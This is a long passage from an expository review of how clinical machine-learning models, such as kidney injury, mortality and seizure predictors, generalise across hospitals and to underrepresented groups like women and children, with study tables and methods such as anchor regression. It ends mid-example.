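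Every six hours, the model predicts the worst stage of kidney injury the patient will reach in the next 48 hours. The stages depend mainly on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Stage 3, the most severe, means a creatinine level more than three times the patient's usual one, or at least 4.0 mg/dL. The team tested the model on a held-out fifth of the veterans and on 99,248 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) gives the AUROC by sex.

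| Injury predicted | VA women | VA men | Michigan women | Michigan men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any stage | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.650 | 0.662 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Injury needing dialysis | 0.893 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.955 |

At Michigan, the model ranked women's risk of injury of any stage as accurately as men's, although women made up only 6% of its training patients. It was clearly worse for women only on stage 3 injury, at both health systems. For stage 2 or worse, its ranking performance was more than 0.1 lower at Michigan than at the original health system for both sexes, a drop far larger than the difference between women and men.

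The Michigan gap of 0.064 for stage 3 injury is well established, because around 700 of the women's stays in the test set involved one. The VA gap of 0.128 is much less certain. Only 94 women in the whole VA cohort developed stage 3 injury, so the test set contained about 20 of them. The published 95% interval for their AUROC, 0.652 to 0.770, is based on 88 six-hourly predictions counted as independent, although several came from the same woman. If each woman counts only once, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.84, which just reaches the men's AUROC.

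The model also overestimated the risk of any kidney injury for women at the VA, while its predictions for men were close to the observed rates. This is consistent with training mostly on data from men, who developed kidney injury in 10.7% of stays, compared with 6.0% for women.

### Adding women from Michigan

Only about 60 women in the VA training data had stage 3 injury. If this shortage were the only problem, training on more women should fix it. Cao and colleagues continued training the model on 33,077 hospital stays from Michigan, half of them women's, which were separate from the test set. This added ten trees to the model, bringing the total to 170. The table shows the AUROC for stage 3 injury before and after this additional training.

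| Test patients | 160 trees | 170 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan women | 0.763 | 0.855 |
| Michigan men | 0.827 | 0.886 |
| VA women | 0.711 | 0.691 |
| VA men | 0.839 | 0.828 |

At Michigan, the extension improved accuracy for both sexes and cut the gap between them from 0.064 to 0.030. At the VA, accuracy fell slightly for both sexes and the gap did not shrink. It rose from 0.128 to 0.138, but with about 20 women affected, that increase is too small to show that the gap widened.

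The Michigan data improved predictions for women in Michigan but not for women at the VA, which counts against a shortage of women as the only cause. If severe kidney injury looks different in women than in men, and the original model had seen too few women to learn the difference, the Michigan data should have improved predictions for VA women too. Men in Michigan also gained 0.059, about two-thirds of the women's gain of 0.093, so much of the improvement probably came from learning how Michigan treats and records its patients.

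Women at the VA were also slightly older on average than women at Michigan (58 against 55), less often white (59% against 81%) and much less likely to have a record of heart failure (6.5% against 23.2%). To test whether these differences explained the result, the team resampled Michigan women until they matched VA women on average age and on the shares who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The extended model's AUROC for stage 3 injury was 0.856 in the matched group, almost the same as for all Michigan women and far above the 0.691 for VA women.

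Cao and colleagues conclude that differences in care are a more likely explanation than differences between the patients. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* likewise suggests that VA hospitals may treat men and women differently, but neither source has direct evidence of this. The team matched patients on four characteristics, some of which were defined differently in the two places. For example, existing conditions came from the year before admission for VA patients, but from the current stay for Michigan patients. Some of the difference in heart failure may therefore come from the records, in which case the matching would have selected the wrong women.

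A fairer test of the shortage explanation would add women from VA hospitals, because the ten trees trained on Michigan patients could learn only patterns found in Michigan. The test would need many years of data, since so few VA women have severe cases in a single year. Later research has not settled the question. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review from October 2026, found that models predicting acute kidney injury still lose accuracy in external tests and that studies rarely report calibration. It calls for results by subgroup before hospitals use the models routinely.

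### Children in the anchor regression study

The VA model's training data included some women, but Londschien and colleagues tested models on a group that was almost entirely missing from the training data, the patients of the children's hospital in Hangzhou whose records make up PICdb. They trained the models on six American and European databases using anchor regression, which discourages reliance on patterns that differ between databases. One task was to predict a patient's creatinine level 24 hours ahead.

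To measure how useful these models were for children, Londschien and colleagues trained local models on small random samples of PICdb patients, increasing from 25. They repeated this 20 times and found the sample size at which the typical local model became as accurate as the model trained elsewhere. For creatinine, fewer than 100 children were enough. PICdb has an average of 2.3 usable creatinine predictions per child, so training on around 230 local predictions gave the same accuracy as training on some 840,000 from about 160,000 patients elsewhere.

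For comparison, outside data were as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients for five of the six main databases, depending on the task. The exception was SICdb, from a hospital in Salzburg, Austria. Its patients are adults, but it was also unusually different from the other databases, so a low figure does not by itself show that age is the problem.

One of the six training databases was a part of MIMIC-III that includes newborns, so the result is not a pure test of adult models on children. The paper counts patients by database, not by age, so it is unclear how many newborns contributed creatinine values. None of the six databases covers the ages between newborn and adult.

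The creatinine model also used patients' weight but not their age, so it could identify a toddler only as someone heavier than a newborn and lighter than nearly all adults. A tree-based model has to put a dividing line somewhere in that gap, and the training data do little to determine where. Depending on the line's position, the model would treat the toddler as a large newborn or a small adult.

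Children's creatinine is normally lower than adults' because they have less muscle. The typical level in PICdb was 52% to 61% of the level in the six training databases. A model that predicts low values will rise towards an adult average would predict too high a level for many children. The study measured squared error, which counts such an offset as error even if the model ranks the children correctly. Part of this error might be easy to correct with data from a few local patients, which would help explain why so few were enough.

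The pool also includes adults from a hospital in Zigong, China, and the researchers kept them out of training too. It took more local patients to match the imported creatinine models there than in Hangzhou, so location in China alone does not explain the result for children. The comparison is imperfect because the Zigong database covers only patients with suspected infections.

Both Chinese databases have few measurements of blood pressure and urine output. For creatinine, Zigong has 3.4 usable predictions per patient, compared with 2.3 in PICdb and 7.7 in MIMIC-IV. Sparse records could explain some of the models' poor performance in both hospitals, but probably not all of the difference between the two. Researchers could check this by removing measurements from the adult records to match the pattern in PICdb, then retesting the same models.

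Sparse measurement also affected how the team defined some outcomes. PICdb has so few blood pressure readings that the usual rule for circulatory failure would have labelled almost no children as healthy. The team had to treat a missing reading as normal if the child was not receiving drugs for low blood pressure, and it made a similar change for kidney injury when urine output was missing. The creatinine and lactate results are easier to interpret because the team could compare each prediction with a measured value. For lactate too, the outside data were only as useful as data from about 100 local children.

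### Seizures and medical images in children

Other studies have tested models trained on adults on children more directly, but for diagnostic tasks such as detecting seizures or reading X-rays rather than for outcome prediction. They are still useful because they isolate the effect of age better than a comparison between Boston and Hangzhou does.

In *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography* (2020), Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues trained one model on recordings of brain activity from Stanford's children's hospital and another on recordings from its adult hospital. They tested each model on both age groups, using short and long clips.

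| Tested on | Clip length | AUROC when trained on the same age group | Loss when trained on the other age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 12 seconds | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Children | 60 seconds | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Adults | 12 seconds | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Adults | 60 seconds | 0.94 | 0.07 |

Each model performed worse on the age group missing from its training data, but the size of the drop depended heavily on clip length. With short clips, the model trained on adults performed fairly well on children, while the model trained on children performed very badly on adults. With long clips, the model trained on adults had the larger drop. The results therefore don't show that either age group is generally the safer source of training data. Each test set contained only about 250 clips, so a drop of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

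Children's seizures more often involve the whole brain at once, which makes them easier to spot in 12 seconds, while adults' more often begin in one area and change slowly. But Saab and colleagues also point out that the two hospitals may have differed in who marked the seizures for training. The study left out premature infants and others whose heads were too small for the standard 19 electrodes, so the results don't apply to them.

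*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to detect an enlarged heart using four collections of mostly adult chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. When tested on healthy Vietnamese children aged up to 10, the models wrongly detected an enlarged heart more often the younger the child was, with a correlation of −0.93 between age and the false-positive rate. The rate showed no consistent pattern with age in healthy adults.

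The cause is probably anatomical. A child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so doctors use a higher cut-off for the heart-to-chest ratio in children. A ratio that indicates disease in an adult can be normal in a toddler, which means the outcome depends on the predictor differently in children. The pattern held whichever collection supplied the training data, including the Vietnamese one, so country is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting the contrast of the images didn't help.

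Most other imaging studies had similar results. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied adult models to children without retraining, and 18 reported worse performance. Models for detecting small growths in the lungs found 68% to 100% of them in adults but only 26% to 68% in children. Performance was worst in children aged two or under. Some of the 20 studies used the same patients, so they are not fully independent, and many relied on selected cases from a single hospital.

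Children are also rare in public imaging datasets. Erdman and colleagues found that they made up less than 1% of patients (4,558 of 489,743) in the datasets that gave enough information on age. Approval for use in children doesn't mean that a product has been tested on them. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI devices labelled for children in 2024. The test data included children for 28 of these devices and came only from adults for 22. There was no information for the other 99.

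### Ethnicity, pregnancy and rare conditions

Differences by race were small in the VA study. For kidney injury of any stage, the original model's AUROC was 0.811 for Black veterans and 0.822 for white veterans. At Michigan, the values were 0.843 and 0.846. For stage 3 injury, the model ranked risk slightly better among Black patients than among white patients at both health systems. Cao suggests this may be because Black patients were well represented in the training data, making up about 20% of the veterans.

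The extension to 170 trees changed this pattern at Michigan, where the AUROC for stage 3 injury rose from 0.793 to 0.876 for white patients but only from 0.819 to 0.852 for Black patients. Black patients accounted for 10% of the stays used for the extension, and white patients for 83%. The update reduced the gap between women and men but may therefore have opened one between white and Black patients. The published intervals for the two groups do not overlap, but they are too narrow because they were calculated as if repeated predictions for the same patient were independent.

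The pregnancy models tested in Nigeria and Ghana, described earlier, were trained on data from pregnant women in other places. Their results concern a change of country and don't show how a general hospital model trained without pregnant patients would perform on them. The imaging studies also provide limited evidence about newborns, because the category "two or under" combines newborns with toddlers.

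A model can predict poorly for patients with a particular disease even when its training data include them. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, predicted death separately for different diagnoses in eICU. Models trained on all patients and then adapted to one diagnosis beat models trained on that diagnosis alone. They were also better calibrated than models trained on all patients without this adaptation. So a single model for the whole unit can give risks that are right on average but wrong for particular diseases, while a small disease group may have too few patients to train its own model.

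A model can also transfer well from a specialised group to a general one. *Validation of a cancer population derived AKI machine learning algorithm* describes a kidney injury model trained on patients at the Christie, a cancer hospital in Manchester, and tested on intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV. Kidney injury was much less common among the cancer patients, yet the model performed about as well as models built and tested on the MIMIC databases. This may be because the training data included both inpatients and outpatients, whose kidney function may have varied widely. The result provides little evidence about how well models trained on general patients work for people with cancer.

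Findings of little or no difference between groups need as much scrutiny as findings of large differences. *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* reports "excellent sex parity" for a model that predicts death in intensive care. The study measured demographic parity, which compares how often a model flags men and women as high risk. A model could flag both sexes equally often and still be much less accurate for one of them. The study's finding on age is more informative because it compares errors. Error rates differed by 8 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 13), and the model was less likely to identify patients under 50 who would die.

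Small test sets can also make accuracy look stable. In *EHR2Path*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) built a model that simulates a hospital stay hour by hour and examined its performance by sex, age and how rare the patient's condition was. They ran 500 simulations for each task. The version they examined identified only 16% of deaths within 24 hours in intensive care. Half of the test patients died, so if the deaths were evenly split between the sexes, there would be about 125 in each group. The difference in sensitivity between men and women would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, more than half of the overall sensitivity. A comparison of rare conditions would be even less precise if fewer patients had them.

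### Three explanations for a gap between groups

A lower score for one group can mean that its outcomes are harder to predict for any model, that the model had too little data on the group, or that the group's care or records differ from everyone else's. Each explanation calls for a different response, and a single AUROC can't distinguish between them. Training a local benchmark on the group and adding data on the group from elsewhere can help identify the cause.

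| Explanation | Local benchmark for the group | Adding data on the group from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to predict | No better than the imported model | Little effect |
| Too little data | Better than the imported model | Helps |
| Different care or records | Better than the imported model | Helps little unless care and records there are similar |

Adults in the seizure study were harder to classify than children from short clips. A model trained on adults reached only 0.82 on adults, while a model trained on children reached 0.91 on children. The difference disappeared with 60-second clips. How hard a group is to predict therefore depends on the predictors used, and a hospital may be able to improve predictions for a hard-to-predict group by collecting different information, even when adding more patients of the same kind would not help.

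Data from fewer than 100 Hangzhou children was enough to match the imported creatinine models, so these children were not simply hard to predict. The imported models' training data lacked something that the local data supplied. The study had only one children's hospital, so it can't show whether the missing information was about children or about Hangzhou. If data from children in another country helped as much as local data, that would point to age rather than location.

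Children and adults differ partly in how doctors treat them with antibiotics. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) compares models trained on children with published results for adults. Switches from intravenous to oral antibiotics made up 0.3% to 1.0% of cases in the children's data but 3.0% in the adult data. A model trained on adults to predict these switches would probably predict too many for children, even if children's bodies responded to infection the same way as adults'.

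The VA women fit the third row of the table best, because data on women from Michigan did not help them, but their severe kidney injuries could still be harder to predict. A local benchmark would be too unreliable to settle this, with only about 60 severe cases for training and 20 for testing. The gap of 0.030 that remained at Michigan after the extension might mean that severe injury is somewhat harder to predict in women generally, or that ten new trees were not enough to offset 160 trees trained mostly on men.

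Researchers can also create these problems one at a time, so that any resulting gap has a known cause. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) sets up two such experiments with kidney injury data on about 24,000 patients. One randomly removes women from the data, and the other makes a laboratory test less common, as if doctors had ordered it less often.

Differences in record-keeping may affect predictions more at some hospitals than at others. When Pike added the timing and frequency of measurements to models trained in Boston, predictions improved at 57% of the 79 larger eICU hospitals but at only 48% of all the eICU hospitals. The same model could therefore predict well at one hospital and badly at another for a group whose records follow an unusual pattern, so a performance gap measured at a single hospital is weak evidence about the group as a whole.

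## Training on more hospitals and more varied patients

Records from a single hospital reflect its own patients, equipment and practices. Training a model on data from more hospitals and a wider range of patients often improves its predictions at new hospitals, but there is much less evidence that it improves predictions for patient groups missing from the training data.

### Why variety might help

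Training on several hospitals dilutes the habits of each one. Suppose the right weight for a predictor varies between hospitals with variance τ². A model trained on K large hospitals of equal size learns roughly the average of their weights, and the expected squared error of that weight at a new hospital is

τ² × (1 + 1/K)

The error is 2τ² with one training hospital, 1.25τ² with four, and close to τ² with very many. Averaging can therefore remove up to half the error, and going from one hospital to four achieves three-quarters of that reduction.

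Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, another version of their paper on the four-database experiment, suggest a different mechanism. Adding hospitals to the training data makes it more likely that one of them resembles the new hospital. If a tenth of all hospitals resemble it, the chance of having at least one in the training data is 27% with three hospitals, 88% with 20 and almost 100% with 200. They think this may be why earlier researchers struggled to find eICU hospitals where models failed. But a similar hospital helps only if the model learns when to apply that hospital's patterns, rather than averaging them with those of the other hospitals.

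Neither mechanism helps much with a group that none of the training hospitals treats. Adding adult hospitals improves the estimate of the right weights for adults, but none of those hospitals resembles a children's ward.

### Pooled training on four databases

Rockenschaub and colleagues trained models on three databases at a time and tested them on the fourth. The table compares these pooled models with models trained on the test database itself. For each task, it shows the databases where local training gave the highest and lowest AUROC.

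| Task | Test database | Trained there | Trained on the other three | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.028 |
| Death | HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 | 0.051 |
| Kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.856 | 0.029 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 | 0.143 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 | 0.029 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 | 0.030 |

In four of the six cases, the shortfall was about 0.03. Pooled models often did about as well as the best model trained on a single outside database. This helps because a hospital usually can't know in advance which outside database will suit it best, and pooling avoids the risk of a very bad choice. On eICU, the kidney injury model trained only on Dutch patients fell to about 0.68, while the pooled model reached 0.804.

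Kidney injury in the Swiss database was the main exception, possibly because simple pooling gives large databases more influence. For this task, eICU made up about two-thirds of the stays in the other three databases, and AUMCdb, the only other European source, made up 8%. If AUMCdb was the most similar to the Swiss database, the American data may have outweighed it.

The pooled models also often overestimated risk, probably partly because outcome rates differed between databases. Across the three databases other than HiRID, 37% of eligible stays involved kidney injury, compared with 23% in HiRID.

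### Separating variety from the number of patients

Pooling data adds patients as well as hospitals, so either could explain a gain in performance. In an early eICU study, *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) used 50,106 stays at 46 hospitals. They trained a logistic regression model to predict death in hospital on data from half of the hospitals and tested it on each of the others. The AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation on the training hospitals and ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 at the new ones. Chance explains part of that range, because a model with a true AUROC of 0.85 could easily score anywhere from 0.77 to 0.93 at a hospital with 500 stays and 40 deaths, but the lowest score is harder to explain by chance.

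Calibration varied too. At one extreme, a hospital had 44% fewer deaths than the model predicted, and at the other, 43% more.

At the largest test hospital, the imported model had an AUROC of 0.849. The AUROC of a model trained only on local patients rose from 0.614 to 0.796 as its training set grew to 2,400 patients. Johnson and colleagues took this as a reason for hospitals to share data. It is a good reason, but the imported model was also trained on many more patients, so the comparison doesn't show that variety itself helped.

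*Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* (Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on the same number of patients from either one hospital or two. The models predicted whether a blood culture taken in the emergency department would show an infection. The researchers trained one model on 6,000 patients from VUMC, a university hospital in Amsterdam. They trained the others on 3,000 VUMC patients and 3,000 from a second hospital, either the Zaans Medical Center, also in the Netherlands, or the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. They then tested each mixed model on patients from the third hospital.

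| Test hospital | Patients | 6,000 from VUMC | 3,000 from each of two hospitals | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 27,706 | 0.739 | 0.756 | 0.017 (0.011 to 0.024) |
| Zaans | 5,961 | 0.742 | 0.752 | 0.010 (−0.002 to 0.023) |

Replacing half of the VUMC patients with Zaans patients improved the model's performance in Boston. But this may be because Zaans patients were better training data for Boston than VUMC patients, not because the model was trained on two hospitals. Testing a model trained only on Zaans patients would help settle this, and that hospital had almost 6,000 of them.

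The mixed model was also less well calibrated in Boston, where it was overconfident in the rare cases it gave high probabilities. Schinkel and colleagues suggest that this may be because of different rates of positive cultures at the training hospitals. They also argue that mixed training would be most valuable for small hospitals that lack the resources to recalibrate a model. Their calibration result weakens that argument, because those hospitals would be the least able to correct a mixed model's probabilities.

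### Newer comparisons with local training

Later studies suggest that outside data mainly help hospitals with few patients of their own. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) compares models trained at one site with models trained at several. According to MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records*, the study used 122,251 intensive care hospitalisations from three American health systems and 12 prediction tasks. Training on all the records combined was only modestly better than training on a site's complete local data, and the benefit was clearest when local data were limited.

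The same study tested federated training, in which hospitals train a shared model without sending patient records to a central database. The shared model was nearly as accurate as one trained centrally, but it did not consistently beat local models. Privacy rules may therefore be less of an obstacle to pooling than they seem, although a hospital with plenty of data may gain little from pooling. The study's three sites are too few to test whether a large pool will usually include a similar hospital.

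*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* also finds that outside data or models are useful only when local data are scarce or unavailable. It compares predictions of death, length of stay and readmission at a European university hospital and in MIMIC-IV. Simple models transferred more reliably than complex ones, which often overfitted to local patterns.

Models trained on many hospitals can fail badly at a single hospital when the outcome depends on local decisions. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models had done very well on an independent set of patients from many institutions, but did much worse at one hospital. Models built there with the same method and data elements performed very well. This is probably because whether a child goes to intensive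 care depends partly on the number of free beds, staffing and local rules, and an average over many hospitals doesn't capture those conditions at each one.

### Adding patients from particular ethnic groups

If a model does badly for a small group, developers could add training data from patients at a hospital that treats more of that group. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this on 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 patients each. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital, or only that hospital's patients from one ethnic group, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, they added 1,000 more patients from the original hospital.

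The table shows the average change in the percentage of correct predictions after adding 1,000 patients from the most helpful, median and least helpful hospital.

| Group | Most helpful | Median | Least helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 points | +0.6 points | −4.1 points |
| White | +2.3 points | +0.7 points | −3.4 points |
| Other | +6.1 points | +1.2 points | −3.4 points |

The typical gain was small, and adding a poorly chosen hospital could hurt performance as much as adding a well-chosen one helped. The best and worst cases are probably exaggerated, because the team identified them from the test results, and some of the differences will have been due to chance.

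Accuracy could also rise overall while falling for some groups. At one hospital, adding data from any of the other hospitals raised accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "other". At another, even adding more of the hospital's own patients sometimes lowered accuracy for the smaller groups.

For logistic regression and a model built from decision trees, accuracy for a group did not reliably improve when the group made up a larger share of the training data, when more patients from the group were added, or when the added patients more closely matched the test hospital's. With an LSTM, a neural network that processes data in sequence, all three factors predicted gains for Black patients but not for other groups. Tan and colleagues give no specific explanation for this. It could be a chance finding, since they tested three factors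 with three models on several groups.

These results count against the simple advice to collect more data on an underrepresented group, but they don't show that such data are useless, because the numbers were often tiny. One hospital had only 42 Black patients to contribute, too few to change a model trained on 1,000 others very much. The test groups were small too. At the hospital where accuracy fell for "other" patients, these patients made up about 5% of the total, or some 21 people in a test set of 400, so one extra mistake would lower accuracy for them by almost five points. Five-fold validation reduces this noise but does not remove it.

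A better guide was whether the added data narrowed the gap between the share of a group that the model flagged and the share that had the event. Tan and colleagues call this gap the mean discrepancy. If a model flags 15% of a group and only 5% have the event, at least 10% of its predictions for that group must be wrong, so part of the gap's relation to accuracy is simple arithmetic. Measuring the gap also requires outcomes from the group, so a developer cannot use it to choose data for patients whose outcomes are unknown.

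The team also recalibrated the models on 200 patients drawn from the same mixture as the training data. They write that combining recalibration with added data improves the worst results, but their figures show this only for white patients. With data from the least helpful hospital, recalibration improved the change for white patients from −3.4 to +1.2 points, but worsened it from −4.1 to −5.9 for Black patients and from −3.4 to −13.0 for "other" patients. Because the recalibration was fitted to mostly white patients, it may be wrong for everyone else.

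### Training on adults and children together

In *Combining adult with pediatric patient data to develop a clinical decision support tool* (2022), Sabharwal, Hurst and colleagues tested whether adding adult records to children's records improves predictions for children. They used about 42,000 planned operations at Duke University's hospitals, about 6% of them on patients aged 18 or under. The models predicted whether a patient would need intensive care or a ventilator after surgery. The team trained some models on 1,815 operations on children and others on those plus about 25,000 operations on adults, then tested all of them on 894 other operations on children.

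| Model | Outcome | Children only | Adults and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Intensive care | 0.945 | 0.942 |
| Random forest | Ventilator | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Regression | Intensive care | 0.930 | 0.911 |
| Regression | Ventilator | 0.860 | 0.821 |
| Regression with age interactions | Intensive care | 0.932 | 0.917 |
| Regression with age interactions | Ventilator | 0.860 | 0.838 |

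Adding adults to the training data made no significant difference to the random forest, which combines many decision trees, but made the ordinary regression significantly worse. A tree can separate patients by age or weight and then use different predictors for each branch. An ordinary regression gives each predictor one coefficient for everyone, and when 94% of patients are adults, that coefficient mostly reflects adults. The risk factors for intensive care did differ with the training data. The forest trained on everyone relied most on whether the patient was having aortic valve or coronary bypass surgery. The one trained on children relied more on weight and height, and its ten most important predictors included repairs of hearts with a single working ventricle.

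Age interactions let a predictor's weight change with age. Adding them to the regression reduced the loss in performance, but the remaining loss was still significant for intensive care, though not for ventilation. These interactions usually make the weight change steadily across the whole age range, which may fit poorly if the real difference is between children and adults.

The choice of predictors may also have hurt the combined models. Sabharwal and colleagues kept a drug or existing condition only if it appeared in at least 0.5% of cases. Digoxin, a heart drug, appeared in 1.1% of the children's cases but in less than 0.4% of all cases. It would therefore be a predictor in the children's model but not in the combined one.

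Even with the random forest, training on children's data gave more suitable alert thresholds. The team set a high-risk threshold at which about half of the flagged patients should need a ventilator. Among the children tested, 46% of those flagged by the forest trained on children needed one, compared with 36% of those flagged by the forest trained on everyone.

The study supports using one flexible model for all ages if maintaining two is too much work. It gives little evidence that adult data improve predictions for children. For ventilation, a regression trained on 1,815 operations on children did as well as a forest trained on 15 times as many operations. The study also doesn't show how well a model trained only on adults works for children, since every model's training data included some children.

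Its result can be reconciled with the finding that simple models transfer better between hospitals. A flexible model can learn separate patterns for adults and children only if its training data includes both. When the data comes from one hospital, the same flexibility lets the model learn patterns that don't apply elsewhere.

### How much outside data are worth

Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) studied the value of outside data on a much larger scale in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*. They pretrained a model on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China. Londschien and colleagues summarise one of their findings as a "square-root" law, in which four times as much external data gives about the same gain as twice as much local data. In symbols, if N outside patients are worth L local ones, then

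L ≈ c × √N

where c depends on the hospital and the task. Suppose 100,000 outside patients are worth 2,000 local ones. Then 400,000 are worth 4,000, and 1.6 million are worth 8,000. Each additional outside patient is worth about a hundredth of a local patient at the start of this range and a four-hundredth at the end.

The law describes an observed pattern that may not always hold, and it doesn't separate the effect of more patients from the effect of more varied patients. Adding ten thousand stays from a hospital already in the training data may help less than adding ten thousand from a new country. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) found something similar with records from Taiwan and the United States in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*. When data were limited, adding records from the other country, with the codes matched, helped more than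 repeating records from one site. However, repeating records adds no new patients, so it is a weak baseline.

A later version of the intensive care model appears to do even better. According to an announcement by CAIM (2026), a medical AI centre in Vienna, it beat local models trained on more than 60,000 stays at a German hospital, Robert Bosch Krankenhaus. But this version had been adapted in stages, and the hospital's own data were part of a collection of over 1.1 million stays, so the result doesn't show how much outside data alone help.

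Adding patients from other groups can help very little with predictions for an absent group. In the anchor regression study, about 160,000 patients from elsewhere were worth fewer than 100 Hangzhou children for predicting creatinine. Even if that value grew with the square root of the number of outside patients, 640,000 of them would be worth fewer than 200 children, and matching 1,000 children would take more than 16 million. The gains would probably stop sooner if the new patients were also adults.

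## Training methods that look for relations stable across hospitals

Pooled training uses any pattern that predicts the outcome in the combined data, including patterns that come from one hospital's practices. Domain generalisation methods are meant to avoid these hospital-specific patterns by comparing the training hospitals. They are based on the assumption that a relation that holds at every training hospital is more likely to hold at a new one.

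Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure whichever hospital gives them. Patients who receive them also die more often, because doctors give them to the severely ill, but the strength of this relation depends on local prescribing. Receiving a vasopressor is a sign of greater danger where doctors reserve the drugs for patients in deep shock than where they start them early. A model trained in the first kind of hospital would therefore overestimate risk in the second.

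These methods have two limits. Hospitals that follow the same guideline can share a practice that other hospitals lack, so a relation can be stable across the training data without being biological. Local practices also carry information about local patients, so a model that doesn't use them usually loses some accuracy at the training hospitals.

### Five methods for neural networks

Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five methods that each change the quantity that training minimises. In the table, Lₑ is the model's average loss (its prediction error) at hospital e, and λ and β set the strength of the added term.

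| Method | What training minimises | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Average of Lₑ | Low error on average |
| GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) | Weighted sum of Lₑ, with weights that grow where the loss is high | Low error at the worst hospital |
| VREx (variance risk extrapolation) | Average of Lₑ + λ × variance of Lₑ | Similar error at every hospital |
| CORAL (correlation alignment) | Average of Lₑ + λ × differences in feature statistics | Similar internal features at every hospital |
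| Fishr | Average of Lₑ + λ × differences in gradient variance | Similar learning at every hospital |
| MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation) | Loss at some hospitals + β × loss at the others after a trial update | Updates that also help elsewhere |

Suppose one model has losses of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50 at three hospitals, and another has 0.32, 0.32 and 0.35. Pooled training selects the first because its average loss is lower (0.30 versus 0.33). GroupDRO selects the second because its worst loss is lower (0.35 versus 0.50). VREx also selects the second when λ is above about 1.5, because the variance of its losses is 0.0002, compared with 0.02 for the first.

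VREx can select a worse model if the third hospital's patients are harder to predict and no model can achieve a loss below 0.50 there. With λ above 10, it would select a model with a loss of 0.50 at all three hospitals over the one with losses of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50, even though the losses are equal only because predictions are worse at two hospitals.

CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in a network's internal features, the numbers the network computes from a patient's record before making the final prediction. The penalty covers differences in the features' averages and in how they vary together. This can remove useful information. For example, the death rate in the Dutch database is almost three times that in eICU, so a feature that measures severity should differ between them.

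Fishr compares gradients, which show how each patient's data would change the network's weights. If gradients vary in the same way at every hospital, the network is more likely to be learning the same mechanism at each. MLDG instead rehearses the move to a new hospital at every training step:

1. Set aside one or two of the training hospitals at random.
2. Make a trial update to the model using the remaining hospitals.
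3. Measure the updated model's loss at the hospitals set aside.
4. Go back to the original model and make the real update, using the losses from both sets of hospitals.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in *Anchor regression* (2018), penalises a model for predicting too high on average at some hospitals and too low at others. For a linear model with weights β, it minimises

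Σₑ [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Xᵢβ)² + (γ − 1) × (1/nₑ) × (Σᵢ (yᵢ − Xᵢβ))² ]

The outer sum runs over hospitals e, and the inner sums run over the nₑ patients at each. The residual yᵢ − Xᵢβ is a patient's outcome minus the prediction. The first term is the squared error that ordinary regression minimises. The second adds up a hospital's residuals before squaring them, so errors in opposite directions cancel, and it equals nₑ times the square of their average. The developer chooses γ. A value of 1 gives ordinary regression, and larger values penalise average errors at individual hospitals more heavily. The anchor is the variable that defines the groups, here the hospital.

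For example, suppose hospitals A and B have 1,000 patients each, and a model predicts the next day's severity score from vasopressor dose alone. The dose averages 4 units at A and 6 at B, with a standard deviation of 2 at each. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, so within each hospital the average score rises by one point for each extra unit of dose. Individual scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The overall average score is 10 at both hospitals, so doses are higher at B because its doctors prescribe more, not because its patients are sicker.

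Ordinary regression gives dose a weight of 0.8 points per unit. Its average prediction is 9.2 at A and 10.8 at B, so the average residuals are +0.8 and −0.8. The penalty for each hospital is then (γ − 1) × 1,000 × 0.8², or 640 × (γ − 1). Minimising the whole expression gives dose a weight of 4 / (4 + γ), which falls as γ rises. The table adds a third hospital, C, where doses average 9 units but patients are again no sicker.

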